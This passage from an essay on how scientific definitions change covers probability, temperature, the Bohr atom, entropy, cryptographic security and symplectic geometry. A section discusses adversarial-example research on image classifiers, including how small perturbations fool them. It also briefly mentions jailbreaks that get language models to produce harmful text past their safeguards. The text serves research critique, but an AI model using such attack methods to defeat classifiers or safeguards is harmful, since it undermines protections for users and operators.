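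Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, distinguishes several uses for a definition of randomness. One is to pick out typical sequences, and another is to measure how much randomness a theorem requires. For instance, Henri Lebesgue proved that a function whose total rise and fall is finite has a slope at almost every point. The Martin-Löf random numbers are exactly the points where every computable function of this kind has a slope. A definition can be right for one theorem and too strict for another, so there may be no single best definition. Werndl found a similar variety of definitions in ergodic theory.

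### What the proofs used

The *law of large numbers* survived all these changes. Bernoulli proved it in 1713 for equally likely cases. A later proof, by Pafnuty Chebyshev, shows why the definition hardly matters. Suppose that n independent tosses give m heads, and that each has probability p of heads. By adding and multiplying probabilities, one finds that the average value of (m/n − p)² is p(1 − p)/n. Large gaps between m/n and p must therefore be rare, since otherwise the average would be larger. More exactly,

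P(|m/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²).

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the proportion of heads differs from 50% by two percentage points or more is at most 6.25%. The proof uses de Moivre's two rules but no definition of probability. The rules hold for both equally likely cases and limiting frequencies because they are true of proportions. Kolmogorov used this fact about proportions to justify his addition axiom.

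| Approach | Addition rule | Law of large numbers | Law of the iterated logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely cases | theorem | theorem | not covered, since it needs infinitely many tosses |
| Collectives | theorem | simplest form true by definition | false for some collectives |
| Kolmogorov's axioms | axiom | theorem | theorem |
| Martin-Löf randomness | taken from Kolmogorov | true of every random sequence | true of every random sequence |

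Most theorems survived because their proofs used only rules that the definitions had in common. The exceptions relied on something more, such as Kolmogorov's last axiom, which isn't true of all limiting frequencies. If you count through the whole numbers, the proportion that are at least n approaches 1 for any fixed n, although no number is at least as large as every n. In 1909 Émile Borel stated a stronger law of large numbers, that the proportion of heads converges to ½ with probability 1. The standard proof uses Kolmogorov's last axiom, though Borel himself was reluctant to assume it. The law of the iterated logarithm also depends on more than limiting frequencies, which is why Ville could find collectives that violate it.

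People who expect to replace a definition can therefore estimate how many theorems they will lose, by checking which of its properties each proof uses. A theorem that needs only the addition rule is fairly safe, but one that depends on which chords are equally likely will probably have to be abandoned.

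## Can research proceed before a quantity is well defined? Cases from physics

Mathematicians kept most of their theorems when they redefined probability. Physicists can also keep track of a quantity by measuring it while its definition changes, but it isn't obvious how anyone can measure something before defining it.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

To make a simple thermometer, you mark the level of a liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between into equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. To check that, you would need to know the true temperature at each mark, which you could only measure with a thermometer. Different liquids also give different readings. In an example from *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name,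 when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he assumed would end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 instead of 40, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. His choice therefore depended on the assumption that a degree of warming takes the same amount of heat in cold water as in hot. René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that the mixture was cooler than De Luc supposed, and John Dalton's implied that it was hotter.

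In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a test that needed much less theory. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings for it, that type is unreliable. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, since two with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. Regnault still used mercury thermometers to correct for the air in the connecting tubes, which was harmless because the tubes held little air and were not very hot.

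Agreement between air thermometers doesn't show that their readings are right, since they could all share the same error. According to NYU's notes, Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature.

### Thomson's two absolute scales

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought Regnault's methods were good enough for practical work, but in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) he still called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance. Sadi Carnot had argued that the work an ideal engine gets from passing a given amount of heat from a hot body to a cold one depends only on their temperatures, whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the interval over which one unit of heat yields a fixed amount of work. He made this scale agree with the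 air thermometer at 0 and 100, but 200 on the air thermometer was only about 180 on his.

Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, like water through a mill. Thomson noted in 1848 that James Joule disagreed, and admitted that the question was still mysterious. By 1851 Joule had persuaded him that engines convert some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson replaced his definition with

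T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂,

where Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice gives out about 273 units of heat for every 373 it takes in, and turns the other 100 into work. If the two temperatures are 100 degrees apart, they must be 373 and 273 degrees above absolute zero.

The new definition changed the numbers a great deal. The 1848 scale had no lowest temperature, because −273 degrees on the air thermometer corresponded to minus infinity on that scale. But the 1848 scale is roughly the logarithm of the new one, so people could convert readings between them.

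An ideal engine has to run without friction, so nobody can build one. Thomson and Joule instead worked out that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show absolute temperature, and then measured how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but most real gases cool slightly. They calculated that at 300 degrees above the melting point of ice, an air thermometer reads about 299.6. The scale that Thomson had called arbitrary was therefore wrong by less than half a degree over the range they covered.

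### Correcting a standard with itself

Joule and Thomson had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they were trying to correct. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this circle by going round it more than once. According to NYU's notes, they wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. You need the absolute temperature T to calculate the correction φ, and you need φ to find T. So you start with the uncorrected reading, use it to calculate φ, correct the reading, and repeat.

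This works because φ is small and changes slowly. For boiling water at standard pressure, φ is about 0.00046. If the temperature you put in is wrong by one degree, the result is wrong by only about 0.0014 degrees, and the next round reduces the error again. Joule and Thomson had stopped after one round. Chang adds that one should check whether the corrections shrink for every gas and whether different gases lead to the same answer.

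Chang calls this kind of process *epistemic iteration*. People accept a standard they have reason to doubt and use it to build a better one, which may show what was wrong with the first. Chang's example, repeated in NYU's notes, is that he can see the scratches on his glasses only because he is wearing them. People first trusted instruments for comparing temperatures because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt. They then learned from the instruments that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel cooler in summer. Elgin's *Iterative Explication* combines Chang's idea with Carnap's and treats explication as a series of steps, each preparing the next.

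Repeated measurement can also show that a concept is no good. Followers of the chemist William Irvine defined absolute temperature as the total heat in a body divided by its capacity for heat. They could then locate absolute zero by, for example, dividing the heat that melts ice by the change in its capacity when it melts. The results were too scattered to give anyone a value to refine. Irvine got −900°F, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace got results ranging from −600°C to −14,000°C, and Dalton's ranged from −4,000°F to −11,000°F.

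### The Bohr atom

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen had an electron circling a nucleus. He allowed only orbits that satisfy

mvr = nh/2π, for n = 1, 2, 3, …,

where m is the electron's mass, v its speed, r the radius of the orbit and h Planck's constant. The electrical attraction, ke²/r², has to equal mv²/r to keep the electron in a circle (e is its charge and k is a constant). Together these give v = 2πke²/(nh). The electron's kinetic energy is ½mv² and its potential energy is −ke²/r, which equals −mv², so the total is −½mv². Putting in the measured constants gives

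Eₙ = −13.6/n² electronvolts (eV).

Bohr assumed that an electron emits light when it drops to a lower orbit, and that the light carries off the difference in energy. For a drop from the third orbit to the second, that difference is 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 eV. Dividing 1,240 by the energy in electronvolts gives a wavelength of 656 nm, which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

According to classical electrodynamics, Bohr's atom can't exist. An electron moving in a circle should radiate continuously, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second. Bohr used the classical law for the attraction between the electron and the nucleus, but assumed that electrons in allowed orbits don't radiate. He knew about the conflict from the start. Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, says that Bohr considered the model preliminary and began modifying it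 immediately, so there was a series of Bohr atoms. Heilbron, in *Bohr's first theories of the atom*, describes Bohr's method as finding the failures of a theory and exploiting them.

Any statement can be derived from a contradiction, but physicists limited what they derived from the one in Bohr's model. They used classical mechanics to calculate the orbits but did not apply classical radiation theory to them. They could also check the model for large orbits, where it should nearly agree with classical theory. In classical theory, the light has the same frequency as the electron's motion. In Bohr's model, a drop from the second orbit to the first produces light with three times the frequency of the motion in the second orbit. For a drop from the hundredth orbit to the ninety-ninth, the light's frequency is only 1.5% higher than that of the motion in the hundredth.

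Lakatos defended this way of working in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He defined a model as something researchers know they will have to replace and already know roughly how to replace. Isaac Newton began with one planet going round a fixed sun. This contradicted his own third law, since the planet must also pull on the sun. So, without needing a new observation, he next let both move around their common centre of gravity.

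Bohr made the same change after Alfred Fowler objected to his explanation of some spectral lines. Bohr had attributed the lines to helium atoms with only one electron left, whose energies his model predicted to be four times those of hydrogen. Fowler pointed out that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, and that letting it move gives 4.0016.

Lakatos thought physicists would have been wrong to stop work until someone found consistent foundations, but he also rejected the idea that they should learn to live with the contradiction. He thought they should develop the theory while still trying to remove the contradiction. Quantum mechanics removed it in the mid-1920s, keeping Bohr's energy levels and his rule for the emitted light but not the orbits. The wait of about twelve years seems to have done little harm, since the faulty model produced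 most of the problems that the new theory had to solve.

Good predictions didn't show that the orbits were real. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model and correctly predicted small splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines without using electron spin, which is part of the modern explanation. Vickers's *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* argues that the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions almost certainly can't explain his success.

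### The Dirac delta

Physicists also successfully used a definition that no function can satisfy. In the 1920s Paul Dirac wanted a function δ(x) to describe something concentrated at a single point, such as the density of a particle with no size. It had to be zero everywhere except at x = 0, and the area under it had to be 1. But if a function is zero everywhere except at one point, the area under it is zero, whatever its value at that point. Dirac acknowledged this when he introduced δ(x).

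The property that physicists use most is

∫ f(x)δ(x) dx = f(0).

One can calculate safely with δ by treating it as shorthand for a rectangle of width w and height 1/w, centred on 0, and letting w shrink at the end. The integral of f(x)δ(x) is then the average of f over the rectangle's base. For f(x) = 1 + x² and w = 0.1, this average is about 1.0008, and it approaches f(0) = 1 as w shrinks. Dirac advised using δ only in expressions that one would eventually integrate. John von Neumann disliked δ enough to set out quantum mechanics without it in 1932, but most physicists kept using it.

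In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz gave δ a consistent definition by no longer requiring it to be a function of x. He defined a *distribution* as a rule that assigns a number to every smooth function φ that is zero outside some finite interval. The rule has to be linear and continuous. An ordinary function g assigns the number ∫ g(x)φ(x) dx, and δ assigns φ(0). Schwartz defined the derivative of a distribution T, by analogy with integration by parts, as the rule that assigns −T(φ′). Let H be the step function, which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its derivative assigns

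−∫₀^∞ φ′(x) dx = φ(0),

so the derivative of H is δ, as physicists had been saying.

Schwartz's definition did not justify every use of δ. For instance, H² = H, so the usual rule for derivatives gives 2Hδ = δ. But H³ = H as well, which gives 3H²δ = δ and therefore 3Hδ = δ. Hδ would then have to equal both δ/2 and δ/3. Multiplying δ by itself also fails, because the area under the square of the rectangle is 1/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. In 1954 Schwartz proved that no way of multiplying distributions keeps all the usual rules. Such products come up in quantum field theory, where physicists need further methods to get finite answers.

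### Entropy and ignorance

Entropy began as a quantity that people could calculate from heat and temperature. If a body takes in heat reversibly, its entropy rises by the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Thomson's ideal engine takes in 373 units of heat at 373 degrees and gives out 273 units at 273 degrees, so it takes in one unit of entropy and gives out one. Real engines increase the total. Later, Josiah Willard Gibbs wrote entropy in terms of the probabilities p of the possible arrangements of a system's molecules, as

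S = −k Σ p log p,

where k is a constant. In 1948 Claude Shannon used the same formula, apart from the constant, to measure uncertainty about a message. Chua, in *Degeneration and Entropy*, quotes a story in which von Neumann advised Shannon to call this "entropy", partly because nobody knew what entropy was and Shannon would therefore always have the advantage in a debate.

In 1957 Edwin Jaynes proposed treating the probabilities in Gibbs's formula as degrees of belief. His rule was to choose, from the probabilities that fit what you know, those with the greatest entropy. Suppose a molecule can have an energy of 0, 1 or 2 units, and you know only that the average is 4/7. Probabilities of 5/7, 0 and 2/7 would fit, but they exclude an energy of 1 for no reason. The choice with the greatest entropy is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, where each probability is half the one before. Physicists had already derived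 in other ways that this ratio is constant for equal steps in energy.

Those other derivations often assumed that the system is ergodic, which is hard to prove and false for some systems. Jaynes argued that even if someone proved that a system stays in one region of its possible states, a person who didn't know which region would have no reason to exclude any of them, and so would make the same prediction. He also acknowledged that finding the same formula in two fields doesn't show that they are connected, and that explaining the microscopic causes of what we observe needs a separate, objective theory.

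Chua argues that this step was a *degeneration*, Lakatos's word for the opposite of growth in a concept. He applies two tests from *Proofs and Refutations*. The first is *superfluity*, or extending a concept in a way that doesn't help solve the problem it came from. Shannon's formula measures how evenly any set of probabilities is spread, whether they are beliefs or frequencies, so Jaynes's method works without his interpretation. The second is *authoritarianism*, or introducing a concept without justifying it by that problem. Gibbs and Ludwig Boltzmann wanted to know how the motion of molecules produces the behaviour of heat. Chua complains that Jaynes sets this question aside and declares "entropy" and "uncertainty" synonymous. Chua quotes the philosopher David Albert, who asked how anyone's ignorance could help make milk dissolve in coffee.

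Chua also criticizes Jaynes's theory for making no new predictions. This seems the weakest part of his criticism, since a better justification for results people already use can be valuable, as it was for δ. Jaynes did address a real problem, which was how physicists can predict so much from a few measurements without proving that a system is ergodic. Chua grants that people use the method widely in other fields, and that his verdict might be different if he had chosen a different original problem. His complaint about the word is more convincing, because later physicists described the entropy of physical systems as ignorance, even though Jaynes had kept his theory of prediction separate from the theory of what molecules do.

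### What measurement holds in place

The dispute about Jaynes doesn't affect how much entropy ice gains when it melts, because any interpretation of entropy has to give the same value. A kilogram of ice takes in about 334 kilojoules as it melts at 273 kelvin, so its entropy rises by about 1.22 kilojoules per kelvin.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that people have less freedom to reinterpret numbers than to redraw categories. Delta could exclude an awkward case by denying that a picture frame was a polyhedron, but readings of 360.5 and 354 differ by 6.5 however people define temperature. Isaac's main evidence is that people can measure the same quantity using different theories. Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a mole from the jiggling of small grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan got a similar result from the electric charge on drops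 of oil. Isaac concludes that such values describe stable features of the world, and that the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen will keep their relative positions even if the theory of temperature changes radically.

Chang doesn't think people can compare a measurement with reality in this way, because they have access to temperature only through thermometers and theories. He judges progress by other standards, such as precision and consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* raises a related worry, that measurements might agree because they share a bias. Using different theories makes a shared bias less likely but can't exclude it. Researchers can work with an imperfect definition without settling this, as long as their readings are stable enough to show whether a new definition is an improvement. Both Chang and Isaac accept that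 physicists had such readings. The kelvin now has another definition, which fixes the value of a physical constant, and existing thermometers remained usable after the change.

By contrast, nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1973 that black holes have entropy, which he described as uncertainty about their interior. Chua cites Christian Wüthrich's argument that Bekenstein's reasoning about information doesn't show that the likeness between a black hole's area and entropy is more than formal. Other philosophers defend Bekenstein's conclusion without using information. With no measured value to test either argument against, much more depends on what people mean by "entropy".

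## Does a definition decide what gets studied? Three cases of lock-in

Thermometers kept working when physicists redefined temperature, so the definition was easy to change. Others are harder to give up. People may keep using a definition they know is faulty because results, tools, standards or careers depend on it (*lock-in*). The definition then affects which questions they ask, and the answers give them more reasons to keep it.

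### Security as keys grow

The early definitions of secure encryption were *asymptotic*, meaning that they called a scheme secure if every polynomial-time attacker's advantage became negligible as the key length k grew. Such a definition describes a limit and guarantees nothing about any particular key length. Suppose the best attacker always wins when the key has fewer than 1,000 bits, and has an advantage of 2⁻ᵏ against longer keys. The scheme meets the definition but doesn't protect anyone with a 128-bit key.

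Concrete security, which Phillip Rogaway and Mihir Bellare promoted, assigns a number, the attacker's advantage, to each pair of scheme and attacker. It does not define when a scheme is secure, so users decide how much risk they can accept.

The choice of definition affects which proofs seem worth finding. A typical security proof converts any attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard. Suppose the conversion divides the attacker's advantage by the number of messages the attacker sees. If nobody can solve the hard problem with an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁰, and the attacker sees 2⁴⁰ messages, the proof guarantees only that the attacker's advantage is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A proof without this loss would guarantee at most 2⁻⁶⁰. Asymptotically, the two proofs establish the same thing, because a negligible quantity times a polynomial is still negligible.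 A theorist who thinks asymptotically therefore has little reason to look for the proof with the better bound.

Rogaway believes that the choice to define security asymptotically influenced the whole field. The field's founders came from complexity theory, which already defined feasible computation in terms of polynomial time. They studied broad relations between kinds of cryptographic object, took little interest in efficiency, and looked down on private-key encryption. Public-key schemes usually allow keys of any length, but a block cipher such as AES allows only a few key lengths, so one can't ask what happens as its key grows.

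Rogaway and Bellare wanted a theory that practitioners could use, and they saw dropping asymptotics as a key part of the plan. Rogaway reports that researchers then published tighter analyses of existing protocols, designed new protocols to get better bounds, and analysed constructions that use block ciphers. This fits his claim but doesn't show how much the definition contributed. He and Bellare wanted more practical work before they changed the definition, and people with that aim might have found another way to do it.

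Any mathematician can see the fault, which is that a limit gives no information about a particular key. Most theorems survived the change, because people could usually extract numbers from the old proofs. The harm was that people left other work undone. Rogaway thinks that theorists could have defined authenticated encryption ten or even twenty years earlier if they had studied what practitioners were already trying to do.

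### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could alter a photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, and yet an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) gave it a different label. Researchers call an input that someone has designed to cause such a mistake an *adversarial example*, and most have studied it under one set of rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x with the correct label y, and may add any change δ that satisfies

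‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker wins if the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The most common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. Another, ℓ₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ limit on changes to each value is 8/255, on a scale where 255 counts as 1, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Changes this small can add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, by pushing every value in the direction that increases it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02.

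Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers about defending classifiers. Many presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes. A popular example was a subtly altered stop sign that makes self-driving cars crash. A vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers don't mind the cropping. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

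The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is moved sideways by one pixel, it looks almost the same, but every value changes by 255. The definition is therefore too narrow and leaves out changes that people would hardly see. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction also defeated it, with a median of six attempts.

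The people who introduced the test knew it was artificial. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 critique, had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. But the best defences came from training classifiers on the test itself, and their robustness didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

### A decade of scores

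Researchers now compare their defences on a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, which runs the same set of strong attacks against each classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 defended classifiers listed there, which are the leading ones, with ordinary classifiers.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Correct under attack | Correct on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
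| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The last column is a demanding comparison because the best ordinary classifiers have different designs from the defended ones. When designs are matched as closely as possible, the defended classifiers in the first row's category lose 7.6 percentage points on average.

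These losses matter because of what Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes about 16 pictures on average against the classifier in the first row, compared with 200 against the best ordinary one. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors in the paper, arguing that for security, how common errors are matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. Ordinary classifiers are weak in this way, since a simple calculation makes them misread nearly any picture. Which classifier is safer therefore depends on what attackers are likely to do.

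The definition is also too wide. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the 8/255 limit, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of such images no longer fit their original label. In one case, people no longer saw a horse in a picture labelled "horse", yet the definition counts a classifier as wrong if it agrees with them. Researchers found this fault by working with the definition, because only attacks on well-defended classifiers produced images that fool people who have time to look. Images that fool an ordinary classifier mislead people only when they have to answer quickly.

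Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judged that even this toy problem remained largely unsolved after a decade. They describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Bartoldson's result suggests that it isn't strictly necessary, since a good classifier *should* change its answer when the picture no longer shows a horse. The work did give researchers some defences with mathematical guarantees and much better ways to test other defences. It had less influence on the people who build AI systems. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples but thought the subject looked futuristic. Researchers still use the definition, for example in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

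### A gap that people worked around

Lock-in can also make people avoid a subject. Symplectic geometry grew out of physics, and deals with spaces whose points can stand for the positions and momenta of moving bodies. An energy function on such a space generates a motion φ. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold conjectured that any such motion leaves many points where they started. *Lagrangian Floer theory, from geometry to algebra and back again* (2025) gives one version as

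#Fix(φ) ≥ Σ dim Hⁱ(M, ℚ).

The left side is the number of fixed points; this version excludes some degenerate cases. The right side is roughly the total number of holes of all dimensions in the space M. It is 2 for a sphere, and a spinning globe has two fixed points, its poles. For the surface of a doughnut it is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Turning a doughnut about its axis fixes no point, but no energy function generates that motion.

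To prove the conjecture, mathematicians needed a way to count the places where two complicated spaces cross, and the count makes sense only if they cross cleanly. The curve y = x², for example, touches the x-axis without crossing it. If you lower the curve by 0.01, it crosses the axis downwards at −0.1 and upwards at 0.1. If you raise it, it never meets the axis. Counting −1 for a downward crossing and +1 for an upward one gives 0 in both cases, so it is safe to shift the curve a little before counting.

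In the general case, nobody could shift the whole space at once. In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono proposed shifting it region by region and combining the counts. They introduced *Kuranishi structures* to make the regions fit together, and announced a complete proof of the conjecture. In Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017), the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calls the error in their paper "a gap in the definition". Dusa McDuff, another geometer, recalls that many people "sort of knew things weren't right" in this paper and several others. But the paper was hard to read, and most geometers kept to special cases that didn't depend on it.

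By the late 2000s they had solved most of the problems they could reach that way. In 2009 Katrin Wehrheim gave a lecture challenging her colleagues to deal with the errors, which also affected a survey McDuff had written ten years earlier. Wehrheim and McDuff sent Fukaya their objections in 2012, sixteen years after his paper. He welcomed them as the first serious mathematical reaction to it, and with his collaborators posted more than 400 pages in response. Fukaya maintains that the original paper was complete. Helmut Hofer, who works on the same foundations, thinks the approach worked but needed much more explanation.

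The theorem still stands. *Lagrangian Floer theory* credits Fukaya and Ono, along with Gang Liu and Gang Tian, with a proof of the general case, though it points readers to more modern treatments. Abouzaid thinks that Kuranishi structures are broadly the right tool, but the field lost research on the general case. He describes this as a collective action problem, because each person had good reason to avoid the difficult foundations, but the subject suffered when nearly everyone did.

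Geometers couldn't have been sure beforehand that the theorem would survive. In the Italian school of algebraic geometry, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi argued from 1921 to 1949 over attempts to prove a theorem about surfaces. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) explains that Henri Poincaré had already proved it by other methods in 1910, and that nobody found an algebraic proof until 1960. Some of Severi's other results were false. In 1946 he published a supposed proof that a surface given by a polynomial of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, which are points like the tip of a double cone. The encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry* notes that one such surface, the Barth sextic, has 65.

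### What keeps a definition in use

The ε limit stays in use mainly because it makes scores comparable. A new defence can join the leaderboard only if it is tested under the leaderboard's rules, and Bunzel notes that researchers usually compare their defences with earlier ones, so readers don't see how much ordinary accuracy each defence loses. The limit also makes scoring easy to automate. A program can assume that any image within ε of a picture of a horse still shows a horse, while a person has to check images with larger changes. Ease of scoring may explain the limit's continued use better than habit does, because Gilmer and colleagues suggested more realistic rules but had no equally simple way to score them automatically.

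Existing theorems held cryptographers back less, since they could translate the old results. In symplectic geometry, the announced theorem discouraged people from repairing its proof, because filling a gap earns less credit than proving something new. Fukaya said that McDuff and Wehrheim's papers contained no new and significant ideas. Hofer disagreed, but anyone considering similar work could expect the same criticism.

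Standards can preserve an old method, as when TLS kept CBC encryption for years after researchers published attacks on it. They can also spread a new definition quickly. From 2004, cryptographers designed schemes to meet the fuller definition of authenticated encryption, and the US standards agency soon adopted two of them. Rogaway reports that by 2012 these had overtaken CBC as the preferred way to encrypt in new protocols.

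Training locks in a definition less visibly, because people may not realize they have a choice. When Rogaway worked on the 1997 definition of private-key encryption, he saw only one reasonable way to write it. Reputation matters too. The obituary *Francesco Severi* says that "nearly everybody has been to school with Severi", and Severi did not accept that his arguments were inadequate.

People also work on a problem because others do. Rogaway and Bellare's first paper on session keys was mostly about a different goal, entity authentication, because it was better known. An entity authentication protocol assures Alice that she has just been talking to Bob. Rogaway thought the goal nearly pointless, since Bob may already have left and Alice has gained nothing to protect the rest of their conversation. He grants that it may be exactly what a smart card needs.

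### The case for a shared definition

Rando and colleagues defend narrow formal problems because they let researchers measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results. Even Gilmer and colleagues provide evidence for this, reporting that three papers had shown 18 defences to be weaker than their inventors claimed. The critics could show this because everyone had agreed on what the attacker was allowed to do. A vague claim that a classifier is "hard to fool" would have been difficult to refute. The definition also has uses that don't depend on security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that attacks can reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, and treats robustness as a separate measure of progress in machine learning.

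Research on language models gives some idea of what happens without a shared definition. Researchers study *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards, but "harmful" has no formal definition and the input can be anything. They often use another model to judge the result, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones. They agree that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can measure it precisely, but they doubt that people who can't solve the narrow problems will solve the broad ones.

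This is a good reason to have a shared definition, but it doesn't show that the current one is worth keeping. A replacement is easier to adopt if people can carry their old results over to it. Cryptographers could start stating exact bounds without discarding asymptotic theorems, and anyone who preferred the old form could usually recover it from the new one. Robustness researchers would have a harder time, because they can't use a classifier's score against changes of at most 8/255 to predict how well it will classify a picture with a line drawn across it.

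## Alignment theory's definitions of an ideal agent

The limit on changes to an image covers one narrow way an AI system can fail. Other theorists have tried, more broadly, to define how a perfectly intelligent agent would behave. They don't expect anyone to build such an agent, but they want a standard for judging real systems. Two of these definitions have long enough histories to compare. One describes an agent learning about an unknown world, and the other a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics.

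### AIXI and a score for intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent now known as AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each environment v starts with the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾, where K(v) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. After each observation, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment would produce the observation and reward it received. It then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, averaged over all environments by weight.

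Suppose one environment has a 10-bit program and another has a 13-bit program. The first starts with 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second. If the first assigns probability 1/2 to each of the next five observations and the second assigns probability 1 to each, the first's weight falls by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 relative to the second's. The second is then four times as likely as the first.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Its score is

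Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾ R(π, v),

where the sum runs over all the environments and R(π, v) is the reward that the policy can expect in v, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, because it maximizes exactly this sum.

Legg and Hutter thought a definition of intelligence should ideally be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. Their measure is formal, but no program can compute K(v) for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly or run AIXI. Hutter had called this the major drawback in the abstract of his first paper. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it makes a practical test hard to build. Hutter still called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), though he added that it was more a formal definition than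 an algorithm.

### An agent afraid to try anything

The measure is also not objective, because its weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. This hardly matters when only predicting a sequence, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such bound holds for AIXI.

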